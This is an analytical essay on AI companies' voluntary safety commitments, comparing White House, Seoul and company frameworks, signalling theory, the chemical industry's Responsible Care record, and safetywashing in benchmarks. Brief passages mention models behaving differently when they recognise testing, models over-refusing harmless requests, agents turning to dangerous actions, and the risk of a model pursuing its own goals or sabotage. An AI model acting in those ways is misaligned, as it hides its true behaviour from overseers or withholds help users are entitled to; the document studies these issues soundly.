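# AI Companies' Safety Commitments: Substance, Marketing, and Policy Without Technical Control

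## What AI companies have promised, and what would make a promise matter

AI safety commitments are public promises by AI companies about how they will test their systems, guard them against theft and misuse, and decide whether to release them. The most closely watched promises come from developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability level of their time. The best known of these developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Most of their promises are voluntary, so a company faces no penalty for breaking one, although California and the European Union have begun to write parts of them into law. A promise's worth depends on both whether the company keeps it and whether keeping it makes anyone safer.

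### The kinds of promise

The oldest kind of promise is a statement of ethical principles. In June 2018 Google said it would not pursue AI work "likely to cause overall harm", including many kinds of weapons and surveillance. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) describes the preceding months of dispute over Project Maven, a programme under which Google analysed drone footage for the US military. Thousands of employees signed a petition against the work and dozens resigned. In February 2025 Google deleted the vows on weapons and surveillance, according to *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Fortune, 2025).

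Governments have also brokered promises from many companies at once. The Biden White House announced one set in July 2023, and Britain and South Korea announced another at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The newest is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed in September 2026 after a meeting with President Trump. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports a four-point plan centred on independent audits and internal controls. The commitments are only morally binding, and the United States continues to rely on self-regulation.

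A safety framework is a company's own published policy for severe risks. Anthropic issued the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and the December 2025 version of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) counts twelve. A typical framework sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous AI ability at which the company must have stronger safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a biological or chemical weapon.

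Usage policies restrict what customers may do with a model. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, its chief executive wrote that officials had threatened to drop the company, label it a supply-chain risk and use the Defense Production Act to make it remove the safeguards (Amodei, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, 2026). Anthropic still refused, and the Pentagon applied the label. A federal judge struck down that designation in August 2026, but an appeal was likely and a second designation was still before another court (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

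Finally, companies make promises about resources and their own governance. In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and pledged a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then.

### The White House and Seoul texts

The 2023 pledge, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, contains eight commitments. In the two on safety, the companies promised to red-team their models (have staff and outsiders attack them to find dangerous behaviour) and to work toward sharing information about risks with each other and with governments. In the two on security, they promised to invest in protecting unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which let anyone who has them run and alter it) and to reward outsiders who report flaws. The other four, meant to earn public trust,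 cover tools for recognising AI-made images and audio, public reports on what each model can and cannot do, research on social harms such as bias and loss of privacy, and the use of AI on problems like cancer and climate change.

Some of the commitments are concrete, such as publishing a report with a significant new model. Much of the rest depends on verbs like "invest in", "work toward" and "prioritize", which almost any level of effort would satisfy. The scope is narrow too. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, point out that in the July version, the provisions about particular models applied only to models stronger than the industry's current best. A company that trailed the leaders could have released model after model without those provisions covering any of them. When eight more companies signed in September,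 the White House changed the threshold to each company's own most advanced model. The signatories also intended the pledge to last only until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

Sixteen companies agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), including Zhipu.ai from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. The central promise is to publish a safety framework in which each company must set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it will keep risk below them, and say what it will do if a model reaches one. In the extreme case, the companies promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

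That last clause ties a decision to a test result, which the White House text never does. But the companies set the thresholds themselves, with input from governments "as appropriate", and they also judge whether the remaining risk is low enough to go ahead. They agreed to be open about how they carry out these commitments, except where that would reveal sensitive commercial information, and to explain how outsiders take part, "if at all".

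### From promise to outcome

A published safety promise prevents harm only if five conditions are met. The wording must make clear what counts as keeping the promise. Someone must measure whatever triggers it. A safeguard must exist and work, and someone with authority must act on the measurement even when doing so is expensive. Finally, people outside the company must be able to see whether any of this happened.

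OpenAI's computing pledge was worded too vaguely to hold the company to it. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team. They said the team never got close to 20% and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. One source added that nobody had told the team how to calculate the share. It might have meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or a percent or two at first and the bulk at the end. Under the last reading, nobody could prove a breach before the middle of 2027, and OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. OpenAI also pledged the computing power to the *problem* and expected many teams to contribute, so it could in principle have counted work done elsewhere in the company. It did not respond to Fortune's questions.

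When a test misses a problem, the result looks like good news. Chan's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* gives several ways this can happen: developers test in a hurry, they do not reproduce the very long conversations in which safeguards weaken, or the model becomes better at recognising its situation, which may make the behaviour harder to bring out. Seven of the twelve policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* include an intention to avoid underestimating a model's full abilities during testing.

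Missing safeguards tend to come to light through incidents. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok made frequent antisemitic comments because of an unauthorised change to its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before any conversation. Chan notes that the August 2025 version of xAI's risk framework described no measures against such changes.

The decision step can fail even when the testing is excellent. The White House fact sheet *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) put the red-teaming promise under a heading about ensuring that products are safe before the public gets them, but the companies promised only to test and to share information. Ee and O'Brien observed at the time, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, that the commitments did not explain how red-team results would affect release. Senior managers did not have to see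 the results before approving a launch, and outside experts had no assurance that they would test the final version rather than an earlier one. A company could therefore find a serious flaw, report it and release the model without violating the wording of the commitments.

Four leading developers agreed at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023 to open their models to outside testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute pre-release access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The White House pledge had no monitoring mechanism. Rubio-Licht (2026) has since reported, in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, talks between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about an industry body that would test advanced models before deployment.

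### Kept promises and effective promises

Compliance means that a company did what it said it would do, and effectiveness means that doing it reduces harm. Either can occur without the other, as these invented examples show.

| | The promised measure reduces harm | The promised measure does not reduce harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Kept** | A company promises to limit access to model weights to the staff who need them, and does so. An employee who wants to steal them cannot reach them. | A company promises to red-team a model before release, and does so. It finds a serious flaw and releases the model unchanged. |
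| **Not kept** | A company promises government testers early access, then withholds it. The testers would have found a flaw that later hurts people. | A company promises to watermark AI-made images and never builds the tool. Any user could have removed the mark with a screenshot. |

Real cases are harder to sort. If Kahn's sources are right, OpenAI's computing pledge belongs in the bottom row, but nobody can say in which column, because the research never happened on the promised scale.

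Researchers can often judge the rows from documents. Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into thirty yes-or-no indicators and searched companies' public disclosures for evidence on each; the average score was 53%. A zero may mean that a company did nothing or that it didn't disclose what it did. Judging the columns requires evidence of what the measure does to an attacker, a user or the model. Wang and colleagues also want companies to show whether they acted differently because of a commitment. The promise on model weights may not have changed much, because it commits companies to treating unreleased weights as core intellectual property, and businesses already have good reason to guard their trade secrets.

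### Promises about conduct and promises about behaviour

A company can promise something about its own conduct, such as "We will not release this model unless it passes", or about its system's behaviour, such as "The model will not help anyone build a weapon". The company can keep the first kind of promise by choosing to, but the second requires technical control, the ability to make a system stay within set limits and to detect, stop and correct it when it does not.

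Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon involved both the company's conduct and its model's behaviour. Anthropic could control whether it supplied Claude for fully autonomous weapons, and it refused. One reason Amodei gave was that frontier systems were "simply not reliable enough" for that use and the guardrails it would need did not exist. However determined the company was, it could not have guaranteed that Claude would perform safely inside a weapon.

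OpenAI has measured how well its models follow its Model Spec, a public document describing how it wants them to behave. The document is strictly a statement of intent, though many readers will take it as a promise. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) wrote 596 test prompts covering 225 of its clauses and had another model grade each answer from one to seven, counting only sixes and sevens as compliant. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute figures too seriously, since they do not weight the prompts by importance or by how often such situations arise. Some failures are trivial, such as a bot writing three haiku when told to reply with one, but the prompts were simple, everyday requests, with no one trying to trick the model. The scores therefore don't measure how often a model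 would do something dangerous. They do show that a model can fall short on easy cases even after its developer has written down the behaviour it wants and trained for it.

Many of the most important promises mix the two kinds. The Seoul clause on not deploying a model is about conduct, and a company can always decide not to deploy. But the clause takes effect only if safeguards cannot keep risk below the threshold, and to judge that, the company has to know how the model will behave with the safeguards in place. If it is wrong, it can follow its own procedure and still release a dangerous model. An unconditional refusal, like the one over autonomous weapons, does not depend on knowing how a model will behave.

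### Marketing or early governance

Sceptics can doubt a safety promise without accusing the company of lying. Freese (2026), in *A Safety Promise Is Not a Safety Mechanism*, bases the case on who holds the power. The same company sets the threshold, judges whether a model has crossed it, stands to lose from stopping and decides what happens next. That may work well while safety and profit align, but it gives the public little idea of what will happen when they conflict. Meanwhile, the company benefits from the promise immediately. Wang and colleagues warn that a promise can create an illusion of significant action while a company changes nothing. It may also reduce the pressure on legislators to act. Ee and O'Brien asked in 2023 whether the White House commitments would be a building block for regulation or an obstacle to it. In 2026, Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies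 weaken safety commitments, study finds* reported that leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. A few months later, the federal government responded to fresh alarm about AI with another voluntary pledge.

The commitments can be defended as early governance because nobody in 2023 knew how to write a good law on dangerous capabilities in AI models. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, several people said that pledges were faster and more flexible than legislation and let policymakers watch prototypes of policy at work. On this view, a promise matters because of what others can build on it. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said the Seoul commitments helped lay the foundation for domestic regulation, and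 the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed them but insisted that regulation would have to accompany them. Praise is to be expected in a press release, but later events partly bear out what they said. California now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework much like the voluntary ones. Published commitments also give critics a standard to hold companies to, and Wang and colleagues could not have scored any company without them.

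Even Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank friendly to self-regulation, says in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* that the newest pledge is a positive step that leaves questions open. Freese would much rather have the commitments than not. The two camps disagree mostly about what companies will do when keeping a promise hurts their business. Google dropped its pledge on weapons. Anthropic kept its own under threat from its government, which is hard to explain as marketing alone, but that promise limited the uses it would sell a model for and did not require it to hold back a finished model while a competitor released one.

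## Why companies make safety promises, and when a promise tells us anything

A company can have commercial reasons to promise safety whether or not it intends to deliver it. Customers prefer suppliers they trust, many researchers want a responsible employer, and legislators may leave an industry alone if it seems to be controlling its risks. Companies in the same industry also share a reputation. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that when one firm fails to regulate itself, the whole industry often suffers. Jennifer Nash, in a National Academies chapter on American trade associations, found that the associations had imposed environmental codes on their members only where citizens and government thought an industry lacked self-control, could not be trusted or was inherently unsafe. The AI industry fits that description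 well, since several of its own leaders have warned of catastrophe.

Careful and careless companies both have these motives, so making a promise is only weak evidence that a company is careful.

### A worked example

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how an action can reveal something outsiders can't observe, using education as his example. An employer can't see directly how able an applicant is, but if less able people find studying much harder, a degree is evidence of ability even when the course taught nothing useful. If a degree took everyone the same effort, employers would learn nothing about ability from it.

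Suppose a reputation for safety is worth $100 million to an AI company. Keeping a certain promise would cost a careful company $60 million, because it already employs testers and plans for delays. It would cost a careless company $140 million. If every company that made the promise had to keep it, the careful one would gain $40 million by promising and the careless one would lose $40 million. Only the careful company would promise, so outsiders could infer from the promise that a company was careful.

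But a company can also make a promise and break it. Suppose outsiders have a 30% chance of detecting a breach, and a company they catch loses 200 in customers, staff and goodwill. Breaking the promise then costs 0.3 × 200 = 60 on average. The careless company expects to come out 40 ahead by breaking its promise, the same amount the careful company gains by keeping its own. Both companies therefore make the promise, and outsiders can't use it to tell them apart. Keeping the promise costs the careful company as much as breaking it would, so if detection became any less likely, it would do better by cheating too.

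In general, let V be the value of the reputation, c the careful company's cost of keeping the promise, C the careless company's cost, p the chance of detection and L the loss that follows. The promise separates the two companies when

c < V < min(C, pL).

The left half means the careful company gains by promising. The right half means the careless company loses whether it keeps the promise or breaks it. In the example, pL has to rise above 100, so outsiders would have to detect more than half of all breaches or, if they still caught only 30%, the loss would have to be more than 333.

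| Expected cost of breaking the promise (pL) | Careful company | Careless company |
|---|---|---|
| Below 60 | Promises, then breaks it | Promises, then breaks it |
| Between 60 and 100 | Promises and keeps it | Promises, then breaks it |
| Above 100 | Promises and keeps it | Does not promise |

Public concern about AI can make promises less informative. It raises V, the reward for seeming safe, which makes faking more attractive unless p or L rises too.

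A promise can also change conduct without revealing anything. Suppose the reputation is worth 150 and the expected cost of a breach is 160. Keeping its word costs the careless company 140, so it now gains by making the promise and would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it. Outsiders still can't tell the two companies apart, but both behave carefully. This is closer to what Thomas Schelling, another economist, meant by commitment. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he studied how people gain by giving up their freedom to change course. One of his examples is a corporation's legal "right" to be sued, a burden that lets it borrow money and sign contracts.

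Timing makes commitment hard for AI companies. A company may promise to hold back a dangerous model years before it has one. By the time it has one, it has already received much of the promise's benefit, and waiting may hurt the company most, especially if a competitor is about to release a model. Whether it keeps the promise then depends on what it would still lose by breaking it.

The numbers above are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for any AI company. The formula is still useful because it shows that vague wording lowers p. OpenAI's computing pledge sounded expensive, but its wording kept p close to zero for years.

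### Policy on paper and work in practice

Organisations can fall short of their policies without anyone deciding to cheat, as the signalling model requires. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt many departments, programmes and procedures because society expects respectable organisations to have them. These bring legitimacy and resources whether or not they improve the work. But general rules often fit daily work badly, and close inspection would document the mismatch. Organisations therefore keep their formal structure separate from the work, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. They state their goals vaguely, leave practical decisions to professionals and make inspection ceremonial. They also avoid information about results. For example, hospitals try to ignore their cure rates, and schools play down measures of achievement.

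Meyer and Rowan expected this mostly where outsiders find the output hard to judge, and AI safety is close to an extreme case. If a company releases a model and nothing terrible happens, it is hard to tell whether the safeguards prevented a disaster or there was never going to be one.

They did not regard decoupling as fraud. Staff who publicly show confidence in a structure also commit themselves to making things work behind the scenes, and this may be the most reasonable way to get their best efforts. Outsiders such as boards, accrediting agencies and governments also often accept credentials and vague goals at face value, because that is easier than inspecting.

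If a company's safety policy can be decoupled from its decisions, its leaders' sincerity is weaker evidence that it will keep its promises than people tend to think. A safety team can be expert and honest, and its written policy detailed, while executives choose the launch date in a meeting that nobody from the team attends. Test results that reach the person who decides on release, and sometimes change the decision, would be evidence against decoupling.

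### The chemical industry's promise

The American chemical industry's experience is close to a test of these ideas. Its reputation fell sharply in the 1980s, especially after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association launched a self-regulation programme, Responsible Care, and required every member to adopt it.

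King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe how the chemical industry's Responsible Care program worked. Its six codes contained over a hundred management practices, which prescribed activities but not results. For instance, a company had to pursue "ongoing reduction of wastes" but could choose its own target, so in principle it could comply by using less paper in its offices. Companies graded their own progress, and no outsider had to check the grades. The trade association, whose approach one of its board members described as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", had never expelled a member for falling short.

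King and Lenox could measure performance without relying on the grades because federal law had required factories, whether or not they belonged to the programme, to report their toxic emissions since 1987. They followed 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit in a given year, and scored each plant by how far its emissions differed from that estimate.

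Firms were more likely to join if they polluted more than their peers, were large, had well-known names or worked in the dirtier branches of the industry. Members then improved more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 points a year on the emissions score, or about a ninth of the standard deviation of firms' yearly changes. This gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, so they were careful about saying that the programme made members worse, but they were more confident that it had not made them better. Compared with the years before 1990, non-members' annual rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, and members' by less than two.

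There are other possible explanations. Members may have reported their emissions more honestly, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The statistical models also explained only a small part of why some firms improved faster than others. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may also have shifted outside pressure onto the firms that didn't join. Membership could act as a "smoke screen" that made firms look alike, so critics could no longer pick out the worst. This fits the middle row of the table above, or possibly the top one.

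Later studies found that the programme increased pollution but reduced accidents. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) compared plants between 1988 and 2001, accounting for firms' choice of whether to join. It found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to similar plants outside the programme. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that membership cut accidents by 69.3%, or about three a year for every hundred plants. An alternative method gave a reduction less than a quarter as large. One possible explanation is that an accident damages the company's own plant and gets into the news, while neighbours bear most of the harm from routine pollution. Companies may have kept the part of the promise that was already in their interest. If AI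 companies behave similarly, they will probably be better at preventing embarrassing chatbot answers than at reducing risks that fall mainly on other people.

The programme made third-party certification compulsory in 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, which covers 1,460 facilities, reports no significant effect on accidents either. This may be because certifiers confirmed that companies had the right procedures, but those procedures did not require a particular result.

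Self-regulation apparently worked better in the nuclear power industry. King and Lenox cite Joseph Rees, who credits the industry's own body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had the support of a government regulator. It twice passed its assessment of a plant to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The industry also had few companies, and regulation limited competition among them. King and Lenox hypothesise from this contrast that self-regulation needs penalties from "informed outsiders". In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King adds that the more effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of legislation, assess compliance clearly and impartially, and have a forum for revising their rules.

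AI researchers would struggle to repeat any of this work. It depended on a legally required, plant-by-plant record of harm that already existed when the industry made its promise, and nobody keeps a comparable record for AI models.

### What a code does to the people who read it

A promise might also change how a company's employees make decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested this in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, using the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computing. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers eleven short dilemmas and asked what they would do. Participants were asked to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half learned that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The other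 half learned that it rested on the ACM code and saw a short version of it.

The code made no statistically significant difference to the answers to any dilemma, among either students or professionals. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company's diesel cars detected emissions tests and ran cleanly only during them. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code chose to write the test-evading software, as did 21 of the 56 who had not. Knowing the news did seem to matter, since none of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen story afterwards had agreed to write the software.

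The experiment measured only intentions, and its sample was too small to rule out a modest effect. The comparison group had also heard that the company was ethical, so the experiment shows only that a code had no visible effect beyond that of such a general statement. Some experiments in other fields have found that codes reduce unethical choices. AI safety frameworks are also supposed to require tests and approvals, so the finding applies more directly to statements of principle like the one Google published in 2018. If such a statement changes conduct, it probably does so through procedures and consequences rather than because employees read it.

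### Ethics washing

Ethics washing is the use of ethical or safety language to gain trust or avoid regulation without a matching change in conduct. In 2018, Ben Wagner accused technology companies of offering ethics as an escape from regulation and argued that they could choose whichever principles suited them. Brent Mittelstadt, in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019), explained why good principles might achieve little even when developers are sincere. He argued that AI developers lacked four things that doctors have: a shared aim, which in medicine is the patient's health; a long professional tradition; tested methods for turning principles into practice; and courts and licensing boards that can punish them.

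Elettra Bietti agreed in 2020 that companies use ethics as cover, but she also warned against treating all moral argument about technology as public relations, which she called ethics bashing. Others defend corporate promises on more practical grounds. Volkswagen's engineers complained to their managers about the cheating software but did not go to the authorities. A public promise gives employees in that position a commitment they can cite and an audience outside the company. Promises also help journalists. Fortune could investigate how OpenAI allocated its chips because the company had published a figure. Legislators can also base laws on voluntary practices, as California did with safety frameworks.

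The critics can answer that all of this depends on the wording, since a promise to act responsibly is too vague to hold a company to. They can also ask whether the promises delayed legislation. Nobody knows whether California would have legislated sooner, later or not at all without them, because there is no comparison group. Wagner did not reject voluntary ethics outright, but listed conditions it should meet, including independent oversight, openness about how a company reaches its decisions, and a clear account of how its commitments relate to the law.

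### Safetywashing

Companies support their promises with test scores, but even accurate scores can mislead. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave that name to presenting improvements in general capability as progress on safety. They combined twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score for each of 26 chat models, then checked whether the models with the highest scores also did best on safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. For reference, the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average.

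Several supposed safety measures also correlated strongly with capability. For MT-Bench, a conversation test that researchers used to measure alignment with human preferences, the correlation was 78.7%. For calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right, the result depended on the formula. One common score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another had only 20.1%. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules, correlated negatively with capability, at between −28% and −43%.

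In Spence's terms, a score that rises whenever a company trains a bigger model does not signal care, because a careless developer can raise it as easily as a careful one. The property it measures can still matter, since a model that makes fewer mistakes is safer for some uses. But it is misleading to present the improvement as the result of safety work.

Newer studies support part of this warning. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. When BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, was scored by accuracy, models' rankings on it matched their rankings on reasoning tests more closely than their rankings on other bias tests. In one BBQ question, the model is told only that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and is then asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may answer "John" because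 it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Companies often report BBQ accuracy as the only bias result for a new model.

Other benchmarks were harder to pass by capability alone. More capable models tended to do worse on tests of privacy and unsafe behaviour. Tests of refusing harmful requests measured something separate from capability, but models that did well on them also tended to refuse too many harmless requests. A company can therefore raise its refusal score by making a model unhelpful. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily AI agents turn to dangerous actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular ranking of general ability.

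A developer who wants a flattering number can also choose among benchmarks. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ranked 18 models on three tests of agent safety and got three different orders. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, came first on AgentHarm, which scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes. A weak model that tries and fails can therefore look as safe as one that refuses. On R-Judge, which tests whether a model can tell if an agent's past actions were unsafe, Llama-3.1-8B came last at recognising harmless records, correctly clearing 4% of them. R-Judge is also flawed, because a model that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.69 on its main measure, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results.

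### Signs of substance

A costly commitment is evidence that a company cares about safety only if a careless company would have been less willing to make it. Any large company can afford a conference, a research grant or a well-designed report. Postponing a launch, refusing a contract, or moving scarce chips and senior engineers to safety work is better evidence. Even then, an expensive safeguard may not reduce harm, so its cost is better evidence of the company's motives than of the safeguard's effectiveness.

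Specific wording makes it possible to prove that a company broke a promise. A promise is probably specific enough if two informed outsiders with the same records would agree on whether the company kept it. They usually need a number, a date and a method of calculation, and it helps to know who makes the decision. Length is a poor guide to how specific a promise is. The chemical industry's Responsible Care program had more than a hundred practices but didn't specify how much a company should reduce its pollution.

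Outside checks deserve more trust when the checkers choose what to examine, measure results as well as procedures, and can publish bad findings or report them to someone with the power to act. The nuclear institute, for example, could go to a regulator. Certification in the chemical industry seems to have changed little, so an auditor's presence alone should not reassure anyone.

How a company acts when keeping a promise is against its interests is the most direct evidence, and the scarcest. A clean record from years when the promise was easy to keep proves little, because a careless company would have kept it too. When a company does change a promise, the timing matters. If it finds that the promise was badly designed, it can say so early, explain the fault and replace the promise with something at least as demanding. A company that discovers the fault only once a finished model is waiting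 for release will find the change much harder to justify.

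## What the written commitments require, and how they have been rewritten

Safety frameworks consist mostly of if-then promises that tie each capability threshold to the safeguards a company must have before it goes further. Anthropic (2026) explains that it chose this form in 2023 to address risks that did not exist yet but could emerge quickly. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months.

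How much these promises restrict a company depends on the wording of each step between the threat and the decision, and on how freely the company can rewrite the promises. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, and dropped the promise to pause in the fifth.

### From a threat to a decision

The section on biological and chemical weapons in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows how the steps fit together. OpenAI begins with a threat of "severe harm", which it defines as an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks a danger closely only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do in 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. In 2025 it stopped tracking persuasion under the framework because persuasion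 did not meet these criteria.

A model meets the "High" threshold if it gives people with basic training "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in making known biological or chemical weapons. It meets the "Critical" threshold if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or could complete the whole engineering process without human help once connected to the right equipment.

To find out whether a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI runs automated tests with scores chosen in advance as warning signs. It can then check the results with slower work, such as laboratory studies or outside evaluations. The testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses, since refusals would hide what it can do, and they treat any single result as a lower bound on its abilities. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, applies "holistic judgment" to all the evidence,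 so the scores alone don't determine whether the model has reached the threshold.

OpenAI must protect a model rated High against misuse before releasing it and against theft while developing it. The advisory group recommends whether the safeguards are good enough, and the chief executive or a delegate decides, including whether to accept any remaining risk. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can act without them, as the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'" under the framework. The board can reverse a decision.

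Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July 2026, covers much the same threat.

| Step | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | More frequent attacks with known biological or chemical weapons | Individuals or small teams causing a catastrophe with such weapons |
| Threshold | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices | Ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training |
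| Test | Automated tests with preset warning scores, then closer study | No fixed test; the company weighs the evidence and reports on it |
| Safeguard | Protection against misuse and theft | Filters, access limits and security at least as strong as those introduced in 2025 |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy |

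OpenAI's text is firmest where it says "do not deploy" for High models and "halt further development" for Critical ones. The standard for safeguards, that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk, is its loosest wording, because two informed outsiders could agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether OpenAI had met it.

The halt is also less strict than it sounds. It applies only until OpenAI has "specified" safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the company had not yet specified its responses to Critical thresholds. Read literally, the rule would let OpenAI lift the halt by writing that specification. But the framework elsewhere requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, so OpenAI would also have to judge that they worked.

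Anthropic's commitments also vary in strength. It promises that it "will maintain or improve on" its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, but only "expects" that these protections will keep meeting its broader safety criteria. It adds that it can't make guarantees against attackers who keep adapting.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". In the February 2025 version of its framework, it described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them "may depend on" whether other organisations did something similar. Anthropic moved to much the same position a year later.

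### The promise to pause and its escape clause

Anthropic's first policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based loosely on the idea that more dangerous models need stricter handling. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels largely undefined. Under the policy, if a model was about to become too dangerous for its safeguards, Anthropic would pause development and deployment until it had better ones.

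As late as May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) called the policy "a public commitment" that Anthropic would not train or release a model able to cause a catastrophe unless measures kept the risk acceptable. A footnote elsewhere in the document made an exception for competition.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund trace this escape clause through the early versions. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency". Anthropic might loosen its restrictions if, for example, "a clearly bad actor" was developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was likely and imminent, and if AI could help defend against it. Version 2, in October 2024, required only that another developer "pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic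 could then lower its own safeguards, although it said it would also invest heavily in making the case for regulation to the US government.

In 2024 the wording changed from describing something close to a war to describing ordinary competition with a less careful company, which was likely to happen sooner or later. From then on, the promise to pause in effect applied only if no such competitor appeared.

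Version 2 also replaced several fixed rules with judgement. Anthropic had promised to test models at least every three months and to keep a sixfold safety margin, measured in effective computing power, between a tested model and a dangerous one. It now allowed six months between full assessments and dropped the fixed margin, because nobody could yet predict abilities precisely enough to choose one. Instead of relying on tests specified in advance, its staff had to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. This could be stricter than a test, since missing evidence would count against release, but outsiders would find it harder to prove that the company had broken the rule.

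Two smaller revisions followed in 2025. Version 2.1 dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models that needed the level below. Version 2.2 narrowed the ASL-3 security standard by excluding all sophisticated insiders from the attackers Anthropic had to withstand. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the biological threat at this level involved many people getting an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than a theft. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic relaxed the standard in the same month that it first activated ASL-3 and had to meet it.

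### The rewrite of February 2026

By early 2026 Anthropic's models were close to a threshold the company had set for AI research. Once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make an "affirmative case" explaining how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced in its public log of policy changes that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold, but that ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The company still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

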